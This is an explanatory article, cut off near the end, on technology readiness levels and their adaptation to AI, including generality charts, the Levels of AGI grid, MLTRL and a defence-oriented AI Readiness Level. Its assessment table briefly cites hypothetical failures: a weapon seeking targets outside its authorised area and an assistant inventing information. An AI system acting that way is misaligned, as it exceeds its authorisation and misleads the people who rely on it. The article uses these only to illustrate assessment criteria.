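# Technology readiness assessment for AI, and why AI advances both gradually and in jumps

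## What technology readiness levels measure

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how mature a technology is. At level 1, scientists have observed and reported a basic principle. At level 9, a finished system has worked in real operation. The grades in between depend on what the developers have built and whether they have tested it in a laboratory, in conditions that resemble real use, or in real use. NASA devised the scale for space technology, and agencies and companies now apply it to aircraft, nuclear waste plants, drugs and software. Before committing large sums to a system, people use the scale to judge whether the parts it depends on already work, and to compare the maturity of different technologies, such as a new engine and a new sensor.

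### From NASA to an international standard

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version of the scale in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, it had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. The original scale stopped at a system that worked in space; the two extra levels cover the finished product and its record in service. The nine-level version spread through *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper by a NASA manager that gave each level a description, an example and a rough indication of cost. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* dates the expansion to that paper, but Mankins said in *From NASA to Startups*, an episode of the podcast Lab to Market Leadership, that he added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s.

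The US military adopted technology readiness levels on the advice of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 1999 the GAO reported that immature technology made cost overruns and delays more likely in weapons programmes, and it recommended wider use of the levels. The Pentagon formally endorsed them in 2001, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Under US law, a major defence programme now cannot normally enter full development until an official certifies that its technology has worked in realistic test conditions, which corresponds to level 6.

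In Europe the scale became a tool of research policy. EU-funded projects began using it in 2012, according to EURAXESS, the European Commission's portal for researchers, and the Commission later used it in Horizon 2020, the research programme that began in 2014. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the scale's "various mutations" along the way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own definitions in *Space systems* (2013), and in February 2026 it completed a review that left the standard in force. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses the ISO version, according to ESA's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*.

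### The nine levels

The table below condenses the definitions in GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). GAO consulted more than 180 experts over several years for the guide, which lists separate evidence for hardware and software. The last column gives the evidence for software.

| Where the evidence comes from | Level | What the developers have | Typical evidence for software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
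| Laboratory | 1 | A basic principle, observed and reported | Research articles, an early laboratory model |
| | 2 | A concept for an application | Analytic studies, small units of code |
| | 3 | Proof that the critical function works in principle | Algorithms running on a stand-in processor |
| | 4 | Components that work together in the laboratory | A stand-alone prototype that solves a full-scale artificial problem |
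| Relevant environment | 5 | Components that work together in realistic test conditions | A system design with critical performance requirements, a plan for a simulation laboratory |
| | 6 | A prototype system that works in realistic test conditions | Measurements of speed, scalability and reliability from a near-final prototype |
| Operational environment | 7 | A prototype that works in the real setting | Critical properties measured against requirements in that setting |
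| | 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | Complete documentation and a schedule for updates |
| | 9 | A finished system with a record of successful operation | Production records that confirm the success |

The laboratory group is loose, since much of the evidence for levels 1 and 2 exists only on paper. The boundaries between the higher levels matter more. GAO defines a relevant environment as one that simulates "the most important and most stressing aspects" of real use. An operational environment is the real setting, with all its requirements. Level 6 differs from level 5 in testing a prototype of the system rather than a set of components. Level 7 requires a prototype of the planned product in the place where people will use it.

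In Mankins's examples, a new solar-cell material reaches level 5 when engineers build it into an actual array, with its power supplies and supporting structure, and test it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. A radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets must be tested in space to reach level 6, because whether it works depends on weightlessness. The Mars Pathfinder rover counted as a level 7 demonstration for later small rovers of the same design. His level 9 example, from 1995, was a new artificial intelligence tool in use at mission control in Houston.

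The hardest part of applying the definitions is deciding what counts as a realistic test. The Department of Defense asks for conditions that represent the full range of intended uses, and warns that a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough. Developers may test the most important uses and extend the result to the others using an accepted method of analysis. The same device can therefore have a high readiness level for a narrow job and a low one for a broad job, so its generality (the range of tasks and conditions it must handle) is part of the assessment.

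### How reviewers assign a level

A technology readiness assessment turns test results into readiness levels. GAO divides it into five steps: plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess each one, write a report, and act on the findings.

Critical technologies are the components that could cause the project to fail. GAO defines a component as critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. To identify these components, the programme's managers usually break the whole system into its parts and ask questions about each one, such as whether anyone has modified it, whether it will run in a different setting from the one it was designed for, and whether it could interfere with other systems. The review team then confirms or corrects the list of critical technologies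 and records why it left the other parts out.

Familiarity with a technology causes many of the mistakes in these assessments. GAO found in 2002 that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of some critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system and missed others. The Department of Defense attributed this partly to its long experience with some of the technologies. In 2015 the Navy left several technologies off the list for its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine programme, and GAO concluded that the assessment understated the technical risk. Technologies left off the list get no readiness level, so the assessment doesn't show whether they are immature.

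GAO recommends that three to five experts from outside the programme carry out the assessment. They agree with the programme's managers beforehand on what evidence would justify each level. They then examine test reports and designs, interview the people who ran the tests, and check that the tested object and the test conditions were close enough to the real system and its operating conditions. If the evidence is insufficient, they can ask for more or decline to assign a level. If the managers dispute a rating, the report includes both sides' evidence. When reviewers group related components together, they give the group the level of its least mature component.

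Independent assessment matters because the people closest to a project have reasons to rate it highly. GAO cites anecdotal reports of managers who influenced ratings under budget or schedule pressure. Assessment can be much looser outside US government programmes. According to EURAXESS, researchers in EU projects declare their own level, and the meaning of a level may differ between sectors. In the pharmaceutical version, for example, levels 1 to 4 run from basic research through preclinical studies. Two projects that both report level 5 may therefore have very different evidence for that rating.

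For any component below the required level, the managers draw up a maturation plan. It sets out the remaining tests, their cost and schedule, the results that would justify the next level, and the point at which to switch to an alternative. The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development with none of its four critical technologies mature, but with a mature backup for each. The programme later replaced all four original choices, and its contract cost still rose by $1.2 billion.

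The evidence supports treating low readiness levels as a warning of trouble more than it supports any precise forecast. GAO's best-known evidence is a comparison of four products in its 1999 report. The Comanche helicopter started development with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101 percent and its schedule by 120 percent. An anti-armour weapon with components at levels 2 and 3 overran its cost by 88 percent and its schedule by 62 percent. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with cruise and voice controls at level 8 had no overruns. Four cases are few, and the two military programmes differed from the two commercial products in many other ways. GAO adds that changes of scope and funding also hurt the Comanche. The Army's Future Combat Systems later fit the same pattern. Five years and $12 billion into the programme, 42 of its 44 critical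 technologies were still immature, and it was cancelled in 2011.

### What a level leaves out

A level records that a technology has worked in a certain kind of setting. It does not measure how far the technology exceeds its requirements, so two products at level 9 can differ enormously in speed or accuracy. The Department of Defense's guidebook adds that levels do not measure whether a design is valid. GAO likewise separates a readiness assessment from judging whether the whole project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

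Technology readiness levels account for safety only if the requirements include it. ISO warns readers not to confuse a technology-critical function, which needs checking because it is new or faces new conditions, with a safety-critical one. An old, familiar part whose failure could kill people might never appear on a list of critical technologies.

The scale also doesn't measure profit or popularity. A technology can reach level 9 after one spacecraft completes one successful mission, even if no one ever buys another. Organisations have built other scales to fill such gaps. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, adds four questions to technology readiness in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026): whether a manufacturer can produce the technology at an acceptable cost and scale, whether buyers have committed to it, whether it meets a funded requirement, and whether the intended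 users are willing and able to adopt it. The Pentagon went further and adopted a standard for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it, which it announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

A level also goes out of date. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. A level can fall when, to use ISO's examples, electronic parts become obsolete or a specialist organisation closes and its skills are lost. Moving an unchanged component into a more demanding system can also lower its level immediately.

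The scale also does not show how long the next step will take. According to ISO, it "gives no indication of the effort and cost" of reaching the next level. A saw-toothed engine nozzle that NASA developed to make airliners quieter went from concept to commercial use in about seven years, a rise that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

This last limit arises because the levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that the numbers give only an order. GAO warns that moving a technology from level 3 to level 4 may not take the same effort as moving it from 6 to 7. In his notes on cost, Mankins expected level 4 to cost several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4. Level 8 is typically the most expensive, and level 9 costs less than level 8.

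Arithmetic on such numbers can therefore go wrong. Suppose one system has two components at levels 3 and 9, and another has two at levels 5 and 6. The first system has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But the labels are arbitrary as long as they keep their order. If we relabel levels 7, 8 and 9 as 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, the first average drops to 4.65 while the second stays at 5.5, so the ranking flips even though the technology hasn't changed. Comparing the lowest level in each system avoids this problem, because the first system's weakest component ranks below the second's under any labels that preserve the order. That is a good reason for GAO's rule against averaging. By the same logic, a rise of three levels in one year is not three times as much progress as a rise of one, and the slope of a chart of levels against time has no meaning.

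### Models, benchmarks and levels

The procedure was developed mainly around hardware and is less suited to software. GAO's experts observed that software built into a machine can be evaluated through the machine's tests, because the hardware limits what the code can do. Standalone software has no physical properties to inspect, and its developers tend to work in short, repeated cycles. Methods for assessing standalone software were still evolving when GAO published its guide.

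Most of today's prominent AI systems are software of this kind, built around a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of that adjustment, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Developers then train it further for particular kinds of work and connect it to a product's other components, such as a data supply or an interface. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

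Under both NASA's and Mankins's approaches, a new model put into a working product does not automatically inherit the old model's record in service. NASA explains that if an engineer proposed a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells, the new idea would start at level 1 while the existing design stayed at level 9. Mankins was less strict and had an upgrade restart at whatever level suited it.

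A benchmark score can rise by a point or less with each new model, but a readiness level changes only when a demonstration succeeds in a new setting. A year of steady improvement may therefore leave the level unchanged, and a single successful trial may then raise it. Some apparent jumps could come from such thresholds. Others may be true discontinuities, advances well above what past progress on the same measure would have predicted.

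## Why an AI system's readiness depends on how general it must be

A household robot's technology readiness level (TRL) depends on how general the robot must be. In 2020, robots that vacuumed floors were ordinary products at TRL 9, robots that could fold laundry were at TRL 3, and a robot that could clean a whole home was at TRL 1. These scores come from *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The report rates each AI technology once for each level of generality. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to more technologies.

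### How the method works

The researchers first choose a technology. They divide AI into seven branches, including perception, planning and robotics, and take examples from each. The 2020 report covered twelve technologies, from machine translation to self-driving cars.

Next they define levels of generality for that technology, each of which must include everything in the level below it. In speech recognition, the first level is a device that responds to a few fixed commands, which companies were already selling in the 1980s. The fourth is a system that understands any speaker in any conditions as well as a native speaker would. They found no standard scale that would suit every technology, so they look for milestones in each one's history. Their rankings usually combine how many kinds of situation the system can handle with how well it copes with poor conditions such as noise. Generality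 level 2 for one technology is therefore not comparable with level 2 for another.

The Joint Research Centre's researchers then assign a TRL to each level of generality, using published research, existing products and a checklist adapted from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They score the best team or company because they expect rivals to copy digital technology quickly. Their evidence is mostly second-hand and their scores describe a whole field, whereas GAO's reviewers examine the test reports of one programme.

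Finally, a panel of specialists reviews the scores. Where the evidence is incomplete or the experts disagree, the researchers give a range, such as TRL 3 to 5. They call the panel independent. Its members had no product to defend, unlike the managers in a weapons programme, but in 2020 ten of the 16 worked at the same Valencia university as one of the three researchers, and four worked at the European Commission, like the other two. The researchers acknowledge that a larger panel and a formal way of combining opinions would make the scores more reliable.

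The chart has generality on the horizontal axis and TRL on the vertical axis. Curves usually fall from left to right, because narrow versions of a technology tend to mature first. A technology in the top right corner would be general and proven in use, and the researchers expect only such technologies to transform society.

### Two worked examples

The table shows the 2022 scores for two technologies.

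| Technology | Generality level 1 | Generality level 2 | Generality level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation agents | Similar agents, fixed trading rules: TRL 9 | Similar agents, complex and changing rules: TRL 3 to 5 | Agents of many kinds, including people, with complex rules: TRL 1 to 3 |
| Virtual assistants | Set written queries in one subject area: TRL 9 | Spoken queries in many subject areas: TRL 7 to 9 | Fully open-ended, with user modelling, routine learning and anticipation: TRL 1 to 3 |

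A negotiation agent is a program that bargains or trades on someone's behalf without a person approving each move. At the first level, it can treat all the other traders as if they behaved the same way and choose the best immediate action. Stock-trading bots do this, and so do programs that bid in the last seconds of an online auction. Many of them follow a few hand-written rules and need no AI. The researchers rated this level TRL 9 but questioned whether trading bots make money for their owners.

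At the second level the rules of the market can change, and agents have to coordinate because pursuing their own immediate gain often leads to deadlock or a poor outcome. The researchers found prototypes, experiments and some patents, but no established products. At the third level the other traders may be erratic, malicious or human. An agent might have to persuade them, form alliances or detect a bluff, so it needs a working model of what they know and want. As of 2020, researchers had studied this only in theory, in simulations and in restricted settings such as games.

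Virtual assistants answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation. The first level of generality covers simple customer-service chatbots, which look for keywords and return prepared answers. The second covers products such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which accept free speech on many subjects and construct their answers. The researchers gave these products a range of readiness levels because companies kept adding and testing features, and the assistants could not yet support people as fully as the marketing suggested. They judged that the third level was still at the research stage.

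### What the shape of a curve can show

The curve for negotiation agents is steep: it drops from TRL 9 to at most TRL 5 in one step. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a steep drop suggests that the next level of generality needs fundamental research and may be a long way off. A flatter curve suggests that the basic ideas already exist and progress could be smoother. If a curve is flat but stays at middling TRLs, the remaining obstacles may be safety, ease of use or public expectations.

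Facial recognition had one of the flatter curves of readiness against generality. It scored TRL 9 for confirming the identity of a cooperative person and for recognising faces in controlled settings. It scored 5 to 9 for crowded public places, 3 to 5 for equal accuracy across demographic groups, and 1 to 4 for people in medical masks. The obstacle in crowded places was partly legal, because companies needed official approval before deploying a finished system.

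The shape of a curve also depends on where the researchers draw the boundaries between generality levels. Splitting one broad level into two or three can turn a steep drop into a gradual one without any change in the technology. And because generality levels and TRLs are both ordinal, the size of a drop has no fixed meaning. The researchers acknowledge both problems. A steep drop is a good reason to ask what is missing, but it can't show how many years of work remain.

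### The assistant scores after ChatGPT

The virtual-assistant chart also dropped steeply between its second and third levels. In November 2022, the same year as the second report, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model that the company had trained further to follow instructions. People could type a question on almost any subject and get a newly written answer.

Open-ended assistants scored low partly because the evidence was old. The 2022 report repeats the 2020 assessment almost word for word, and its scores describe the best systems of 2020. The new edition added a separate chart for large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers gave these models high TRLs for language tasks, and wrote that GPT-3 could answer questions, write essays and summarise long texts almost as a person would. But they did not use that evidence to revise the assistant chart, which still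 rated open-ended assistants as early research even though such models are their main component.

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave on stage and Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. It had 500 million in March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. CTV News reported that it reached 900 million in late February 2026. By December 2026 it had passed 1.2 billion, and more than 100 million people were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they may include some people more than once because one person can have several accounts or devices. OpenAI's research acknowledges this problem, according to Radar Digital's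 *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

The early figures matter more for readiness than the later ones. TRL 9 requires a record of successful operation, and ChatGPT had one for typed conversation by the end of 2023. Growth since then reflects adoption, which the TRL scale does not measure.

The next table applies the researchers' definitions to evidence from late 2026. It splits the third level in two because open-ended conversation matured before the rest of that level.

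| What the assistant must do | TRL in the 2022 report | TRL in late 2026 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer set written queries in one subject area | 9 | 9 | Customer-service chatbots were already established products |
| Answer spoken queries in many subject areas | 7 to 9 | 9 | Siri and Alexa have been in public use for more than a decade, and ChatGPT also accepts speech |
| Hold an open-ended conversation (part of level 3) | 1 to 3 | 9 | ChatGPT's record since 2022 |
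| Also model the user, learn routines and anticipate needs (all of level 3) | 1 to 3 | 7, provisionally | Companies offer personal agents, but user counts don't show how well they learn |

The last row is the hardest to score, because a good answer to a typed question is not evidence of user modelling, routine learning or anticipation. User modelling means building up a picture of the person the assistant works for, routine learning means picking up that person's habits, and anticipation means acting before anyone asks.

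All three depend on keeping information for weeks or months. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapted psychological tests to compare AI models with a well-educated adult, found that long-term memory storage was a critical weakness of the models. That result is more than a year old, and a product can partly compensate by saving notes about the user outside the model. But memory is an essential component here, so weak memory limits the whole assistant's readiness level.

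OpenAI gave its December 2026 user figures at a press briefing about expanding personal AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a particular person. If ordinary people are using agents that remember them and act on those memories, the technology has been demonstrated in its real setting, which is TRL 7. A higher score would need evidence that the agents learn routines correctly and anticipate needs without taking unwanted actions. A strict reviewer might ask for that evidence before giving any score.

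### Which forecasts held

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also used the assistant chart to look ahead, first reconstructing the technology's history. They put work towards conversational voice assistants at TRL 1 to 3 in the 1990s, when IBM's first smartphone relied on menus. The work reached TRL 3 to 7 in the 2000s, when Google's voice search and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson were in development, and TRL 7 to 9 in the decade after Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011.

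From this history they predicted that the third level "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs". They were right about open-ended conversation, which scored between 1 and 3 in 2020 and became a mass-market product within about three years. Voice assistants had taken about two decades to go from early research to finished products.

High investment and the already widespread use of assistants such as Siri were the reasons given for expecting progress, but this explanation was only partly right. ChatGPT came from a company that, as CTV News noted, had never sold a consumer product, so an existing base of assistant users can't have been essential.

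The rule about steep curves did worse. It implied a long wait for the third level, but a large part of that level arrived soon. The researchers could reply that the fundamental research was necessary and that language-model developers had already done much of it. That defence is reasonable, but it means that readers cannot use one technology's chart alone to judge how far away the next level is. The researchers had also noticed that the distance could be short, since Google took a language model called BERT from a new technique to a working part of its search engine in less than a year.

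Two of their broader expectations are harder to grade. They thought that assistants that can handle very general tasks could bring a major transformation in the years to come. ChatGPT's large audience is consistent with that but does not prove it. They also suggested that ageing populations might halt the rapid adoption of new technology, and ChatGPT's growth shows no sign of this. None of these forecasts came with a date or a probability, so nobody can score them strictly. The researchers acknowledged that people are "still terribly bad at predicting" which products will arrive, even in the short term.

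### Benchmarks as evidence of readiness

Benchmarks could make the scores less dependent on opinion. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest matching each benchmark to the TRL whose test conditions it resembles. Video games count as simulated environments, so a good result in them is evidence for TRL 5 if the test covers only some components, or TRL 6 if it covers a complete system. Tests of self-driving cars can be evidence for TRL 7. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests for data scientists, uses real cases in some of them. Winning models from those contests could be used immediately, which is evidence for TRL 8.

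Choosing a pass mark is difficult. Suppose a face-recognition test has 10,000 photographs, of which 3,000 are blurred or noisy, and a system identifies every clear face and none of the others. It scores 70 percent. The system is excellent for clear photographs and useless for the rest, although its score might suggest a fairly good general system. It should get a high TRL at a low level of generality and a low TRL at the next level up.

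For this reason the researchers want much higher pass marks, such as 99 percent. A system that scores 99 percent on the same test makes only 100 errors. Even if all of them are on noisy photographs, it has correctly identified 2,900 of those 3,000 faces, or about 97 percent. But the high mark protects only against failure on large groups of cases. If noisy photographs made up 1 percent of the test, a system could get every one of them wrong and still pass.

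The researchers observe that moving from 70 to 80 percent on a benchmark usually just takes time, while moving from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than incremental work. A pass mark of 99 percent would add another threshold where steady improvement produces a sudden change in level.

A benchmark pass mark, however high, doesn't help if developers have tuned a system to the benchmark instead of the real problem. Such a system could reach TRL 7 but never TRL 9. The researchers left fully matching benchmarks to TRLs for later work, so most of their own TRL scores still depend on expert judgement.

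### How funders can encourage narrow research

If narrow technologies reach high TRLs sooner, people who must reach a high TRL have a reason to choose narrow problems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that many funding calls unintentionally encourage this. Since Horizon 2020, European calls have often asked for a particular TRL, and some encourage applicants to demonstrate their technology in a single field. Applicants can then pick a field where their techniques happen to work, add adjustments that are useful only there, and report a high TRL for a result that may not transfer to other fields. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues are especially concerned about programmes meant for new and speculative technologies, where a general solution would be most valuable.

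They argue this from incentives and give no count of projects that narrowed their aims. Their own account of robot vacuum cleaners also supports the opposite view. By giving up on general cleaning, manufacturers created a successful product, along with companies and customers who could pay for the next step. But having that money didn't ensure that anyone would spend it on broader work. The 2020 report found that the companies were competing by adding voice assistants and video calls, while robots that could handle objects remained in the laboratory.

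The researchers advise funders to consider generality as well as readiness, and to ask applicants who start with a narrow problem how their solution could extend to other problems. They also warn against asking for too much generality. They argue that a project that promises "artificial general intelligence" without defining it further can't be properly evaluated.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed replacing this single threshold with a grid that rates systems by both performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The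 examples below come from the 2023 paper.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers doing small tasks for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
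| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A system earns a rating in the general column only if it reaches the standard on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues put it at level 1 because it was weaker at most other things, such as mathematics. Models have improved a great deal since. *A Definition of AGI* uses a different scale, on which 100 percent would match a well-educated adult. It gave 27 percent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57 percent to GPT-5, released in 2025.

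The grid and the readiness charts sometimes classify the generality of the same system differently. The Joint Research Centre put Siri and Alexa at the middle of its three levels because they answer questions on many subjects, while Morris and colleagues put them in the narrow column. The grid has only two columns, so it has no category for systems of intermediate generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the earlier grid for lacking an intermediate category.

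The ratings are also less exact than the percentiles make them seem. Morris and colleagues call their examples approximate and leave open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100 percent. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that attempts to measure general ability still lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

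The grid's largest difference from a readiness scale is that it leaves out the test environment. Morris and colleagues did this deliberately, under the principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If a system shows that it can do the tasks, they count it as having the ability, whether or not anyone uses it. They reasoned that requiring deployment would mix technical progress with legal, social and ethical obstacles. They ask for test tasks that resemble work people value, but a system could in principle earn the top rating from laboratory tests alone.

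They acknowledge that a system can perform below its rating in use. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They rated it Expert because it drew better than most people can, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best work. A readiness assessment would treat the interface for writing instructions as one of the system's components and test it with real users.

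## Readiness scales designed for machine learning

Since 2019, several research groups have built readiness scales for machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples. They argue that a successful test is weaker evidence for a learned system than for an engine or a solar panel.

A machine learning system's performance depends on its training data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of an image-recognition model trained mostly on desert terrain, which may struggle in jungle. Mechanical parts usually fail in predictable ways, so engineers can learn a lot from a few tests. But a model can pass a demonstration in its operational environment (TRL 7) and still fail on an input that differs from its training data. A model can also become less accurate after release because conditions change, even if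 nobody alters it.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* that in some kinds of machine learning, two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce models with very different performance. They also cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. The reviewers found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

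### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Lavin and colleagues, who work in companies, universities and NASA programmes, adapted spacecraft engineering methods for software teams, which work faster. Their scale, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), has ten levels.

| Level | Name | What the team does | What reviewers check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First principles | Develops ideas and mathematics, sometimes without data | The research lead judges whether the idea is sound and new |
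| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers check the scientific method |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Tests the model in simulations or on benchmarks | Whether the results support the claims and can be reproduced |
| 3 | System development | Rewrites rough code as a sound prototype | Engineers join the review and check the code |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Tries the model on real data for a possible application | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
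| 5 | Capability | Makes the model part of a larger application | Whether the research requirements are complete and the product requirements agreed |
| 6 | Application development | Brings the code up to product standard | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 | Integration | Connects the product to existing systems | Data supply and test suites |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Tests the final system under expected conditions | Every requirement, and whether to release |
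| 9 | Deployment | Monitors and maintains the system in use | Regular reviews for as long as it runs |

MLTRL levels don't match ordinary TRLs number for number. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, treat MLTRL 4 as equivalent to TRL 5, and MLTRL 6 and 7 together as equivalent to TRL 7. The two scales line up again only at levels 8 and 9.

A project moves up a level by passing a gated review, a meeting at which a panel either approves the move or lists the work still to do. Researchers dominate the panel early on, and product managers, engineers and eventually users join as the project matures. Every panel also goes through the organisation's ethics checklist.

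Lavin and colleagues consider level 5 the hardest to leave, because the organisation then has to commit money to turning research into a product. They say companies usually avoid the problem by taking an existing model, adjusting it with their own data and releasing it, which skips levels 5 to 7. Under MLTRL, a team using an existing model can start at level 3 but can't skip any level after that.

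The team records the evidence on a TRL Card, a short document that it extends at each level. The card names the owners and reviewers, gives the versions of the code, model and data, and lists assumptions and known weaknesses. One sample card describes a level 4 tool that helps doctors examine images of brain tissue. The card lists an accuracy above 97 percent on the five main types of brain cancer, but the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. That accuracy may therefore not hold at a hospital with a different scanner.

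Teams also calculate a risk for each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure by the importance of the component, rated from 1 to 10. A component of importance 8 with a 25 percent chance of failure has a risk of 2. The probabilities are estimates, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test first than as a measurement.

MLTRL differs most from the ordinary scale in its "switchbacks", which send part of a project back to an earlier level, where it must pass the reviews again. Some happen because engineers find that a piece of technology is missing while joining components. Reviewers order others, often for business reasons. The rest are built into the process. For example, any change to a released system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. Lavin and colleagues see these returns as a normal part of development and think that trying to eliminate them could stifle useful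 ideas.

Monitoring begins before release. At level 8, a team can run the model on live data without letting its predictions affect anyone, and watch for errors. After release, automatic logs record the statistical properties of the inputs and the model's predictions. If the inputs drift away from the training data, the team can investigate before users notice a problem. The logs are especially useful when the correct answers arrive late, because the team can compare those answers with the model's earlier predictions.

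### The meteor cameras

NASA's CAMS project, which began in 2010, uses hundreds of ordinary security cameras to record meteors. Scientists originally collected the hard disks and decided by hand whether each streak of light was a meteor. In 2017 a team began to automate this work, and Lavin and colleagues describe how the automation progressed through the MLTRL levels.

At level 1, the team studied what appeared in the recordings besides meteors, including satellites, aircraft lights and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At level 4, a review panel of scientists, engineers and product managers helped the team deal with unbalanced data. At level 5, the team built a website where anyone could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's identifications. Users' comments led the team to a new training technique that improved the model.

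Just before release, the team tried a method for learning from the project's many unlabelled recordings. It raised test scores slightly but wasn't finished, so the team sent that feature back to level 7 and released the rest. In use, the model mistook fireflies and other insects in Australia and New Zealand for meteors. The system can now send uncertain cases to scientists. The camera network has grown sixfold, and the project has discovered ten new meteor showers.

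This account illustrates well how the levels work, but it is weak evidence that they caused the success. The scale's own designers wrote it, and they had no similar project without MLTRL for comparison. The work also began about three years before the first MLTRL paper, so the team may have assigned some of the level numbers afterwards.

### The AI Readiness Level

MLTRL is mainly a way to organise development, while the AI Readiness Level is designed for officials who must decide whether to use a system in national security. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) proposed it in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. They interviewed defence experts, who considered the ordinary TRL an ineffective measure for AI, according to Vasquez and colleagues. Under this scale, a system can advance only if it meets a minimum standard in each of five areas.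 The examples below come from Browne and Bailey, who developed the five areas further for combat systems.

| Area | What assessors check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement | A weapon that looks for targets outside its authorised area fails |
| Justified confidence | Whether tests in varied and difficult conditions give good reason to trust it | An assistant that invents information in 10 percent of trials is not ready |
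| Governance | Whether someone is responsible for the system, tracks its versions and can shut it down | An independent organisation has certified it |
| Human readiness | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when to doubt it | Key staff have trained with it before its first deployment |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use | A drone's model that learned only from summer images scores low for winter |

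The minimum standards mostly depend on how the system is used. A 5 percent error rate might be acceptable in a system that gives advice but not in one that controls a weapon. Commanders with an urgent need could still deploy a system that only partly meets one standard, if they record the shortfall and plan for it.

Browne and colleagues applied the scale to hypothetical systems and found that high TRLs often hid serious gaps. According to Vasquez and colleagues, some systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on the scale. This shows that the two scales can give nearly opposite ratings, but because the systems were invented, it doesn't show how often that would happen with real products.

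### RAIL and its caps

In August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues combined three earlier methods into a single nine-level scale. They took the test environments from the Joint Research Centre's work and several definitions from MLTRL. They also drew on six AI-specific readiness measures that Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer proposed in 2019 in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations*. The combined scale shares the abbreviation AIRL with the separate AI Readiness Level, so calling it "the unified scale" avoids confusion.

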